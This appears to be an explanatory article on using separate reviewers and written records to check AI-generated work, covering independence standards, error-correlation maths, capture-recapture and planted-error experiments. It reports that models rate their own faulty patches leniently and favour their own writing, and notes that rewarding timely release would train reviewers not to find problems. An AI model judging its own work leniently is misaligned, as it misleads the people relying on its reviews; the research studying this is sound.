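# Separate reviewers and written records as checks on AI-generated work before release

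## What it means to separate author from reviewer and keep a written record

In separate review, someone other than the producer checks a piece of work before its release. The people or programs involved usually also keep a record of how the work was produced, what the check found and what somebody decided to do about it. Software teams, space agencies and banks relied on both practices long before language models existed. Both are now used for AI-generated work because AI systems write code, reports, legal briefs and research papers in quantities that people struggle to read, and a second reading by an AI model costs very little.

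The author is the person or AI model that produced the work, and the reviewer is the person or model that checks it. A model can review its own work, but it counts as a separate reviewer only if it checks the work in a new conversation.

### One wrong figure, read three times

Suppose a retailer asks an AI model for a report on customer complaints. The model counts the complaints in a log, finds 500 in spring and 360 in summer, and writes in the summary that complaints fell by 28%. Then a branch sends in 50 summer complaints late. The model corrects the summer total in the table to 410 but doesn't update the summary. The finished report now gives a fall of 28% on its first page, but the figures in a later table show a fall of 18%.

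The retailer asks the model to reread the report in the same conversation, which makes this a same-session review. The model may well notice the mismatch, but the conversation also contains the first count, the calculation and an early draft, all of which support the wrong figure of 28%. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, argues that this kind of history anchors the model's judgement, so that it rationalises its work instead of scrutinising it. This explanation is a hypothesis, because Song measured how many errors reviewers caught and did not measure anchoring itself.

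In a fresh-session review, the reviewer doesn't see the production history. In Song's procedure, the user copies the finished work into a new session with a standard prompt to check its factual accuracy, internal contradictions, fitness for the intended setting, possible misreadings and gaps. The reviewer typically has 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or fewer to read, while the production session may have run past 50,000. For the complaints report, it has a summary, a table and no reason to favour either. It divides 90 by 500, gets 18% and reports a contradiction. It can't resolve the contradiction, though, because it can't tell whether the summary or the table is out of date.

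To settle it, the reviewer needs the work record, which contains the stored commands, code, raw outputs, sources and intermediate results. The reviewer finds two logs with two counts there, sees that 410 is the later count, and can tell the retailer which number to change. The work record also exposes errors that rereading would not reveal. If the model had overlooked the late complaints altogether, the summary and table would have agreed on 28% and both would have been wrong. However, a record that contains the author's reasoning gives the reviewer some of the history that a fresh session excludes.

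### Counting hits and misses

Each fault that a reviewer reports is a finding, rightly or wrongly. A finding that names no real fault is a false alarm. Say the complaints report contains 10 errors, and a reviewer makes 8 findings, of which 4 are real:

- Recall, the share of the errors that the reviewer found, is 4/10 = 40%.
- Precision, the share of the findings that are real, is 4/8 = 50%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / (0.50 + 0.40) = 0.44, or 44%.

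F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low when either one is low. A reviewer that flagged every sentence of a 200-sentence report containing 10 errors, each in a different sentence, would have 100% recall and 5% precision. The ordinary average of those is 52.5%, but F1 is about 10%. F1 also gives a missed error and a false alarm the same weight, which is questionable when the missed error leads to a lawsuit and the false alarm takes two minutes to check.

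Measuring recall requires knowing how many errors the work contains. Nobody knows this for real work, so experimenters insert known mistakes, called planted errors, and see which ones reviewers find. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). A scoring formula then matched findings to planted errors by position (within five lines), shared keywords and type of error. Reviewers in fresh sessions averaged 4.5 findings per piece, of which 1.4 matched, for a precision of 31.5%, a recall of 27.1% and an F1 of 28.6%. This scoring is a little unfair to reviewers because any genuine flaw that the experimenter did not plant counts as a false alarm.

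Outside experiments, people usually estimate the total number of errors by counting those that turn up later. In 1976, Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* defined "error detection efficiency" as the errors found by an inspection divided by all the errors in the product before it, which is the same as recall. For one program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements and later testing found 8 more, so the efficiency was 82%. Acceptance testing and six months of use found no more errors. The total of 46 leaves out any errors nobody noticed, so 82% is an upper bound on the true efficiency.

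### Ways of being separate

A reviewer can differ from the author in session, model, information, manager or incentive. Starting a new session is the easiest change. Using a different model (cross-model review) takes little more effort and is done in the hope that the second model makes different mistakes, but it adds little where both models miss the same errors. The reviewer can have less information than the author or more. Song's fresh-session reviewers saw only the work, a second group also saw the prompt that produced it, and the retailer's last reviewer saw the complaint logs.

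An AI reviewer can have the equivalent of a manager and incentives. If the author's program launches the reviewer, picks its instructions and can shut it down, the author is in effect the reviewer's manager. If the reviewer's developers reward it whenever a report goes out on time, they are training it not to find problems.

Both ideas come from safety-critical engineering. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes independent verification, in which a separate team checks the software while the developers build it. Technical independence means that the team forms its own understanding of the problem, preferably with its own tools. Managerial independence means that an outside organisation decides what to test and when, and reports its findings to the developers and management at the same time. Financial independence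 means that the developers do not control the budget. A team can have one kind of independence without another. For example, the safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director rather than to the Shuttle programme, but part of its money came from that programme. Air Force officials also told the council's committee that the farther the checking team is from daily development, the longer its findings take to arrive.

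The software verification standard IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2005), since replaced by a later edition, ranks five arrangements by how independent the checkers are from the developers. The highest, "classical", requires rigorous technical, managerial and financial independence. In the lowest, "embedded", the checkers work side by side with the developers, who control the checkers' assignments. An AI agent that launches its own reviewer belongs at or near the bottom of this scale. Classical verification is expensive, and NASA's *SWE-141* requires managers to arrange independent verification only for human spaceflight, projects costing over a billion dollars and some other high-stakes categories.

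Ordinary software got a lighter form of review. Fagan, a manager at IBM, set up inspections with about four people, namely the designer, the coder, a tester and a trained moderator, ideally from an unrelated project. They looked for errors in meetings of at most two hours, and the moderator then followed up until the programmers had fixed every one. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) traces the idea to hardware, where engineers had to scrap parts with an error cast in silicon, and recalls that colleagues at first ridiculed him for applying it to programs. His inspections only partly separated author from reviewer, because the coder usually talked the others through the material. The inspectors therefore heard the author's account of the work, which a reviewer in a fresh session does not.

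Banks divide work between people mainly to prevent manipulation, rather than honest slips like the retailer's stale 28%. According to the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), supervisors who examine major losses from poor controls typically find that one person held conflicting duties, such as running both the trading desk and the back office that processes its trades. That person can then hide losses or take money. The remedy is commonly called the "four-eyes" principle, under which the Central Bank of the UAE's *Article (2): Internal Control Framework* lists cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. A second signature may deter a thief even when the signer barely looks, but it can catch a wrong number only if the signer reads the report.

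### The old standard, adapted to AI agents

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, October 2026) applies this scheme to AI agents that write software. It keeps technical and managerial independence but replaces financial independence with "incentive independence", which means that nobody may tie the reviewer's objective to the author's success. It calls the author the builder and the reviewer the verifier, and adds working rules for both.

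Their first rule is that the author's own tests never count as evidence on their own. An agent that misreads its instructions will write tests that repeat the misreading, so its faulty code will pass. An agent that reads them correctly still tests only what it thought of. The second problem is the one Sion and April saw. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services, five times each, and used 46 planted faults to compare its tests with those of a verifier running the same model in a fresh session. The programs were correct every time, but the author's tests had gaps. For example, in one service, a key that prevents duplicate payments had to belong to the user and not to the login session. The author got this right in its code but never tested it. The author's tests missed the faults planted in that rule and a similar one in all 10 trials, while the verifier's tests caught them in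 6.

Across all the faults, the verifier detected 95.4% and the author's own tests 85.1%. The difference comes from only a few faults, as the verifier did better on 11, the author on 1, and they did equally well on 34. Taken at face value, the verifier's tests would also have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, partly because the experimenters' test software could not run some of the tests. Fixing that problem only reduced the count to 8. Since no faulty program reached the gate, the experiment can't show how often the gate would stop one.

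Another rule forbids the verifier to make repairs. The verifier returns a counterexample that records the input, what the program did and which requirement that breaks, and the author fixes the problem. Sion and April reason that a verifier who makes repairs becomes a second builder, with a builder's incentives. If the retailer's reviewer rewrites the summary, someone else has to review the new sentence. Fagan had limited inspections to finding errors for a different reason. He reported that adding even one more objective made inspectors noticeably worse at finding them. Sion and April did not test their version of the rule, because none of their verifiers made repairs.

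Under the remaining rules, the verifier writes its first tests from the specification and freezes them before it sees the program. The author never sees those tests, so it cannot write code merely to pass them. The closing report lists what nobody verified, and a human decides whether to release the program. This reporting stage is still only a proposal, as Sion and April produced no such reports in their study.

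### Three kinds of record

The work record lets a later reader redo the work. With the two complaint logs and the counting commands, anyone can check whether 410 is right without relying on the reviewer's conclusion.

A review record lists each finding, the decision on it and the reason for that decision. The retailer's might note that the summary and table disagreed, that the table was right because of the late complaints, and that the author changed the summary. It might also note that the reviewer called "summer" undefined and that the author rejected this, pointing to a footnote. A later reader can check whether anyone dismissed a real error, and can count the false alarms. Fagan's moderators had one day to write up their records, which listed each error by line, type and severity, and by whether something was missing, wrong or superfluous. An empty list could mean that the report was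 clean or that the reviewer made little effort. The format that Sion and April propose addresses this by giving every requirement a status, including "not verified", so the record shows what people knew when they approved the release.

An error ledger is a running log of errors caught and corrected across many pieces of work. People add entries but never delete them, so a later reader can trust that the count is complete, at least for the errors that somebody logged. The retailer can treat one stale summary as an accident, but if the ledger shows a fourth this year, someone should recompute every summary figure from its table. Fagan used past errors in a similar way, having inspection teams study a ranking of recent error types before they started.

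Stored records helped Song find a problem in Song's own study. While reusing the session records for later work, Song noticed that 92% of the finding descriptions from one run of same-session reviews also appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Because nobody could confirm that the descriptions were unedited model output, Song dropped the run. The advantage of a fresh session over a single same-session review had been statistically significant across runs (p = 0.043), but it no longer was without that run (p = 0.26), and Song published the correction. Raw model output might have settled whether the run was sound, but the records didn't include any.

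### How common self-review is

Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...*, reported in November that 47% of respondents to a LeadDev survey said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI code review tool and stands to gain if companies worry about how they review code.

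The 47% figure does not distinguish between agents that do this in the same session and agents that do it in a fresh one, which are quite different practices. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, although 58% said they grasp the intent of such code without understanding every detail. Few of these organisations can tell how well any of this works. In the survey, 22% of respondents said theirs track the defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs keep no code review metrics.

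## How much a second reviewer can add in theory

Suppose a report contains 100 errors, and each of two reviewers misses 30 of them. Together they could miss anywhere from 0 to 30, depending on how much their misses overlap.

### The chance that both miss

Suppose one reviewer misses a randomly chosen error with probability q1, and the other with probability q2. If the misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer missing an error doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, both miss it with probability q1 × q2. When q1 and q2 are both 0.3, that is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 errors in 100.

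If the misses are not independent, their covariance comes on top:

P(both miss) = q1·q2 + ρ·√(q1(1 − q1))·√(q2(1 − q2))

The term after the plus sign is the covariance, and ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. ρ is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the reviewers miss exactly the same errors. With both miss rates at 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105. Adding this to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 gives 0.195, so the pair misses 19.5 errors in 100.

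One reviewer alone misses 30 of 100 errors. Adding a second catches 21 of those if the two reviewers' misses are independent, 10.5 if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, and none if ρ is 1. For two reviewers with the same miss rate q, the gain as a share of all errors is (1 − ρ)·q(1 − q), so a correlation of 0.5 halves it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use the same formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* for two language models that both accept a false claim. They point out that a less correlated reviewer may not help much, and may even hurt if it is also less accurate. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the joint misses from 19.5 to 17.4. If the correlation stays at 0.5 but one reviewer is replaced with one who misses 20% of errors, the joint misses fall to 15.2.

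### Some errors are hard for everyone

Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if they have no training, tools or history in common. Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other 50 are hard and each reviewer misses half. Suppose also that, on any given error, whether one reviewer misses it doesn't affect whether the other does. Each reviewer misses 30 errors, 5 easy and 25 hard. Of the errors the first reviewer misses, the second will miss about 0.5 of the easy ones and 12.5 of the hard ones. About 13 errors therefore get past both reviewers, instead of the 9 that would if all the errors were equally hard to catch. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.19 between the reviewers' misses.

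Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the programs vote on each output. They defined θ(x) as the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the average of θ², which exceeds the square of the average θ by the variance of θ. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. In the reviewers' case, the average of the squares is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13, and the variance is the extra 0.04.

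*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies this model to finding faults in a single program. It shows that repeating one method brings diminishing returns, because the faults that survive the first pass are disproportionately the hard ones. A third reviewer of the same kind would reduce the 13 errors to 6.3, compared with the 2.7 expected if all three reviewers missed errors independently.

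A second reviewer can add more if they find different errors hard to spot than the first does. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods. They showed that the resulting programs could in theory fail together less often than programs that fail independently. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of numerical errors and 50% of logical ones, the other does the reverse, and the report has 50 of each. Each reviewer alone misses 30 of the 100 errors. If their misses are independent within each type, both miss about 5 (0.1 × 0.5 = 5%), compared with 9 if their misses were independent across all errors (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%).

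Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the effect of a second reviewer with data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 ran tests. Among the testers, 94% missed one fault that only 15% of the readers missed, while 81% of the readers missed another that only 28% of the testers missed. From the miss rates for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two readers would miss 24.4% of the faults, two testers 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. If the reader and the tester missed faults independently of each other, the mixed pair would miss 20.6%.

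The results for pairs are calculations, because the students worked alone and nobody observed actual pairs. The mixed pair did better than independence would predict in only one of the two programs. But it beat both a pair of readers and a pair of testers in both programs, which is the comparison that matters to someone choosing a second reviewer.

### Testing independence with 27 programs

In the early 1980s, some engineers hoped to check programs without working out the right answers. They would run two versions of a program on many inputs and accept any output on which both agreed. This method is safe only if the versions rarely make the same mistake.

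In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that a common test would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

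Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a z-statistic of 100.51, above the 2.33 needed at the 99% level.

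About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of those cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students named surprisingly similar parts when asked what had given them trouble. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. The experiment covered only one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, so the tenfold excess may not apply to other software.

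The result carried over to AI authors working on the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common shared mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, thin triangle. An AI reviewer that checked such a program by solving the problem again could easily make the same mistake and approve the program.

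Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio of programs and let each trio decide by majority vote, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. However, one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all the single programs. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

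### How often language models err together

Reviewers can miss the same errors because those errors are hard to find, and language models may also do so because they share training data and methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both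 got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

Random choice is a low baseline, because a tempting wrong answer will also attract unrelated test-takers. Kim and colleagues' figures also don't measure how often both models err, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula above. They matter most when a reviewer works out its own answer and compares it with the author's, because a shared wrong answer then looks like confirmation. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models, as the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

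Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied how useful a panel of models is. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer.

To count the effective votes, suppose that n votes each have variance σ² and that the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of k independent votes has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

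k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel of nine is worth exactly two votes when ρ is 0.4375. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 on the sentence pairs, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. When the task was choosing the better of two responses in the RewardBench benchmark, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, since k can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 votes at a correlation of 0.391.

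The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

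Some of those shared errors may be defensible readings, because the human annotators often disagreed with each other. But that can't fully explain the correlation, which was no lower on RewardBench, where the right choices are fixed.

Effective votes are also a better guide to voting than to finding errors. Reviewers looking for errors usually pool their findings, so one reviewer can report a fault without needing a majority to agree. The benefit of adding reviewers then depends on how often they all miss the same error. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that pairwise correlations cannot determine this rate for three or more models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all 17 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a statistical model fitted to the correlations. By contrast, all 52 models tested on graduate-level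 science questions did not fail together on any of 130 questions, but these were multiple-choice, and with that many models some will be right by luck.

The measured benefit of choosing a reviewer from a different company is small. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether a claim was true from the internal activations of each of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Reviewers who search a document for faults may differ more than models that judge fixed claims. *When Does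 a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that findings overlapped by 52% within one model and by 37–46% across models.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The overlap between the errors two reviewers find can also indicate how many errors remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch have tags. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

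Let one reviewer find n1 errors and the other n2, with m errors on both lists. If the misses are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first, m/n2, estimates the first reviewer's recall, n1/N, where N is the unknown total. Rearranging gives:

N ≈ n1·n2/m

In the report with 100 errors, each reviewer finds 70. If their misses are independent, 49 errors appear on both lists, and the formula gives 70 × 70/49 = 100. Together the reviewers have found 91 different errors, so the estimate of 9 remaining errors is correct.

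Reviewers who tend to miss the same errors also tend to find the same ones, which makes m larger and the estimate smaller. The table applies the formula to the cases above.

| Relation between the reviewers' misses | Errors on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated errors remaining | Actual errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49 | 100 | 9 | 9 |
| Half the errors easy, half hard | 53 | 92.5 | 5.5 | 13 |
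| Correlation of 0.5 | 59.5 | 82.4 | 1.9 | 19.5 |
| Opposite strengths | 45 | 108.9 | 13.9 | 5 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the estimate suggests that about two errors remain when almost twenty do. The method is therefore most reassuring when the reviewers are most alike. Readers can't detect this problem from the lists alone, because errors that both reviewers missed appear on neither list.

Studies of human inspectors also found that the method tends to underestimate. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software inspections do not fully meet, and propose correcting the estimates with a factor based on past experience. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, compared several versions of the method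 and found none accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. A team with two AI reviewers would do better to remove false alarms first and then treat the estimate as a rough minimum. A false alarm that appears on only one list raises n1 or n2 without raising m, which pushes the estimate up.

The calculation also needs a record of each reviewer's list from before they compared notes, and a merged list alone is not enough. A reviewer who has read the other's findings will repeat some of them, which enlarges the overlap.

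### When adding a reviewer makes the work worse

All of this assumes that the author makes the same number of errors whether or not a reviewer will check the work. Suppose the author makes 100 errors and the reviewer catches 30%, so 70 reach the reader. If the author takes less care because someone else will check, and makes 143 errors, a reviewer who still catches 30% lets about 100 through, as many as if there had been no reviewer. Any further increase makes the released work worse than it would have been without one.

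For a reviewer with recall r, the author's errors can increase by a fraction r/(1 − r) before the released work becomes worse than it would be without review. This break-even increase is 43% when recall is 30% and 400% when recall is 80%, so a weak reviewer's benefit is much easier to cancel out. The 43% figure assumes that the extra errors are as hard to find as the old ones. If they are careless slips and the reviewer catches 60% of them, the break-even increase is 75%.

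Advocates of N-version programming once recommended a similar trade. According to Knight and Leveson, they argued that each program could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting would make up the difference. One proposal suggested that teams could skip elaborate development procedures and get software by mail order from hobbyists. These arguments assumed that the programs would fail independently, which Knight and Leveson went on to disprove.

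People tend to feel less obliged to act when others could act too, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility". The best-known experiments, on bystanders in emergencies, make it plausible that an author with a reviewer would take less care, and the same worry applies to hospital double checks. But they don't measure how many more errors a programmer or lawyer would make, so the 43% threshold is a calculation with no measured increase in errors to compare it with. Planted-error experiments can't provide that measurement, because the experimenter fixes the number of errors before the review starts. Researchers would need to compare the drafts authors write when they expect a review with those they write when they don't.

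When an AI writes the work, the person who would otherwise have read it is the most likely to relax. If that person used to catch 40 of 100 errors and now leaves the job to an AI reviewer that catches 30, the number of released errors rises from 60 to 70. If both had read the work and missed errors independently, the number would have fallen to 42.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe the pressure to skip that reading. They ran groups of AI agents on research problems and within weeks had more notes, drafts and proofs than they could review, even though a fresh agent had to review every result. They estimate that a full review would take them months. They argue that scientific publishing assumes authors have already checked their own work, and that no number of later reviews can replace that check. By the arithmetic above, however, a reviewer who catches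 enough errors can make up for a missing first reading. In the last example, this would take a recall above 40%, and more if the author and the reviewer share many of their mistakes.

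## Planted-error experiments on who does the review

Researchers distrusted self-review before anyone compared it with review in a fresh session. According to Song, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) showed that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and that trying could make it worse. Also in 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 recognises its own writing and linked this to a preference for it, according to *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026).

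Neither finding proves that authors make bad reviewers. A model may fail to fix its reasoning because it doesn't know the right answer, and it may prefer its own text because that text is better. To rule out these explanations, an experimenter has to keep the error the same and change only who appears to have made it.

### One error, two apparent authors

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and let the model continue. The "blind spot" compares how often the model then reaches the right answer:

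blind spot = 1 − (success after its own error) / (success after the user's error)

Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models. The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's recovery rate when the errors are its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.21/0.60 = 65%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models had the knowledge to correct themselves. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which typically show polished answers with no self-correction.

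Most of the blind spot disappears in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had blind spots of 11%, −3% and −5% on Tsui's three sets of problems, compared with 46%, 69% and 32% for the ordinary model it came from. (A negative figure means that the model recovered from its own errors slightly more often than from the user's.)

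Tsui's test was not much like a review, though, because nobody asked the models to check anything. They could only notice the mistake as they carried on. Tsui also took errors that models had made naturally and not corrected, and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. This change of apparent author led the models to catch only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors.

Khullar and colleagues came closer to a real review, and varied the session and the author separately. Models wrote patches for software bugs and rated how correct each patch was, either in the same response, in the next turn or in a new conversation. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. In a new conversation, models rated a working patch above a faulty one in about 99 of 100 random pairs (an AUROC of 0.99). The figure fell to 92 in the next turn and 89 in the same response. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated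 patches by GPT-5, the figure stayed at 99 even if the conversation presented the patch as Claude's own work. Models were therefore more lenient only when they rated their own patches in the conversation where they had written them, and this mostly raised the ratings of faulty patches.

GPT-5, a reasoning model, was lenient towards its own faulty patches. Reasoning therefore seems to remove most of the blind spot that Tsui found, but not to make a model a neutral judge of what it has just written. GPT-5, from August 2025, was the newest model that Khullar and colleagues tested, so current models may behave differently.

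### Song's ten kinds of review

Song's two studies used full reviews of longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean. Each had five planted errors: a wrong fact, a contradiction, something that would fail in its intended setting, a passage that readers would misunderstand and a missing element. One planted error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days.

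The first study used 360 sessions to compare four ways for Claude to review this work. The second added 540 sessions with three outside models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every combination of reviewer and setting covered all 30 pieces three times. In the table, "request" means the prompt that produced the work.

| Reviewer and setting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
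| GPT-5.4, work and request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4, work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Author's model, fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Author's model, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work and request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work and request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
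| Author's model, fresh session, work and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Author's model, same session, second pass | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song compared fresh-session review of the work alone (28.6%) with each of the other nine conditions, correcting for the number of comparisons. Only the second pass in the same session (21.7%) differed significantly (p = 0.011). The fresh session's 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review was not significant once Song dropped a run with doubtful records. GPT-5.4's 3.7-point lead over the fresh session was not significant either. With only 30 pieces of work, these results don't show that the three are equally good.

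The one significant result also has a possible flaw. The script for the second pass included an instruction to concentrate on parts the model had not flagged before, so the model may have left out errors it had already reported. The reviews in the first study also differed in language, with fresh sessions replying in English and same-session reviews written in Korean. The scoring formula compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, which could have lowered the English reviews' scores. If so, the fresh sessions did better than the table shows.

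Chance also had a large effect. Fresh-session review scored F1s of 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7% in its first, second and third runs. This 13.5-point spread is wider than the gap between the best and worst rows of the table. The first version of Song's paper tested only the first run for significance and reported that fresh sessions beat all three alternatives. Anyone who tries two review methods once each on a handful of documents is likely to be misled in the same way.

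The ranking of set-ups also depended on the kind of work. On the tutorials, all six outside set-ups (F1 of 30.1% to 42.1%) did better than all four that used the author's model (17.4% to 24.5%). On code, the author's model in a fresh session came first with 40.7%. Song did not test these differences for significance, but a team that mostly checks documents has more reason to try an outside model than the overall averages suggest.

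Outside models introduced some false alarms of their own. By a rough keyword count, 187 of their 1,995 false alarms reflected gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in 136 of those the reviewer said that a real feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer whose training data predates a tool could easily make this mistake.

### What two reviewers find together

Song also compared which errors each review found. In the first run, the author's model, reviewing in a fresh session, found 56 of the 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4, which also saw only the work, found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the errors, so together they found 85 different errors (56 + 64 − 35).

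If the two had missed errors independently, they would have had about 24 in common (56 × 64/150) and found 96 together. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31. Someone who didn't know the true total and estimated it by capture-recapture would get 56 × 64/35 ≈ 102 errors and conclude that 17 were still in the work, when 65 were.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two by the author's model, fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
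| One by the author's model, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 (29 pieces) | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| One of each, on the same 29 pieces | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two reviews by the author's model (21 more, p = 0.006), but the experiment can't separate the benefit of a different reviewer from the benefit of a stronger one. GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the author's model found in two reviews, so the mixed pair may have won simply because it included the better reviewer. In that case, two reviews by GPT-5.4 would do about as well as the mixed pair. The mixed pair was only 4.1 points ahead of them, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3.

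A third reviewer added almost nothing. With Gemini 2.5 Pro included, the total rose from 85 errors to 87.

Song looked for the same advantage in public data from another benchmark, where older models had judged whether 900 AI responses contained errors. The mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty responses than two reviews by the author's model, which is within the margin of error. A small fact-checking test was more favourable to mixing. Across 12 news articles with 43 known errors, the author's model found 55.8%, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% and the two together found 86.0%. Each figure pools three reviews per model, so the combined figure includes six. Precision was at most 15.5%, so an editor would have had to sort through more than five findings that matched no known error for each one that did.

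### When models review each other's real mistakes

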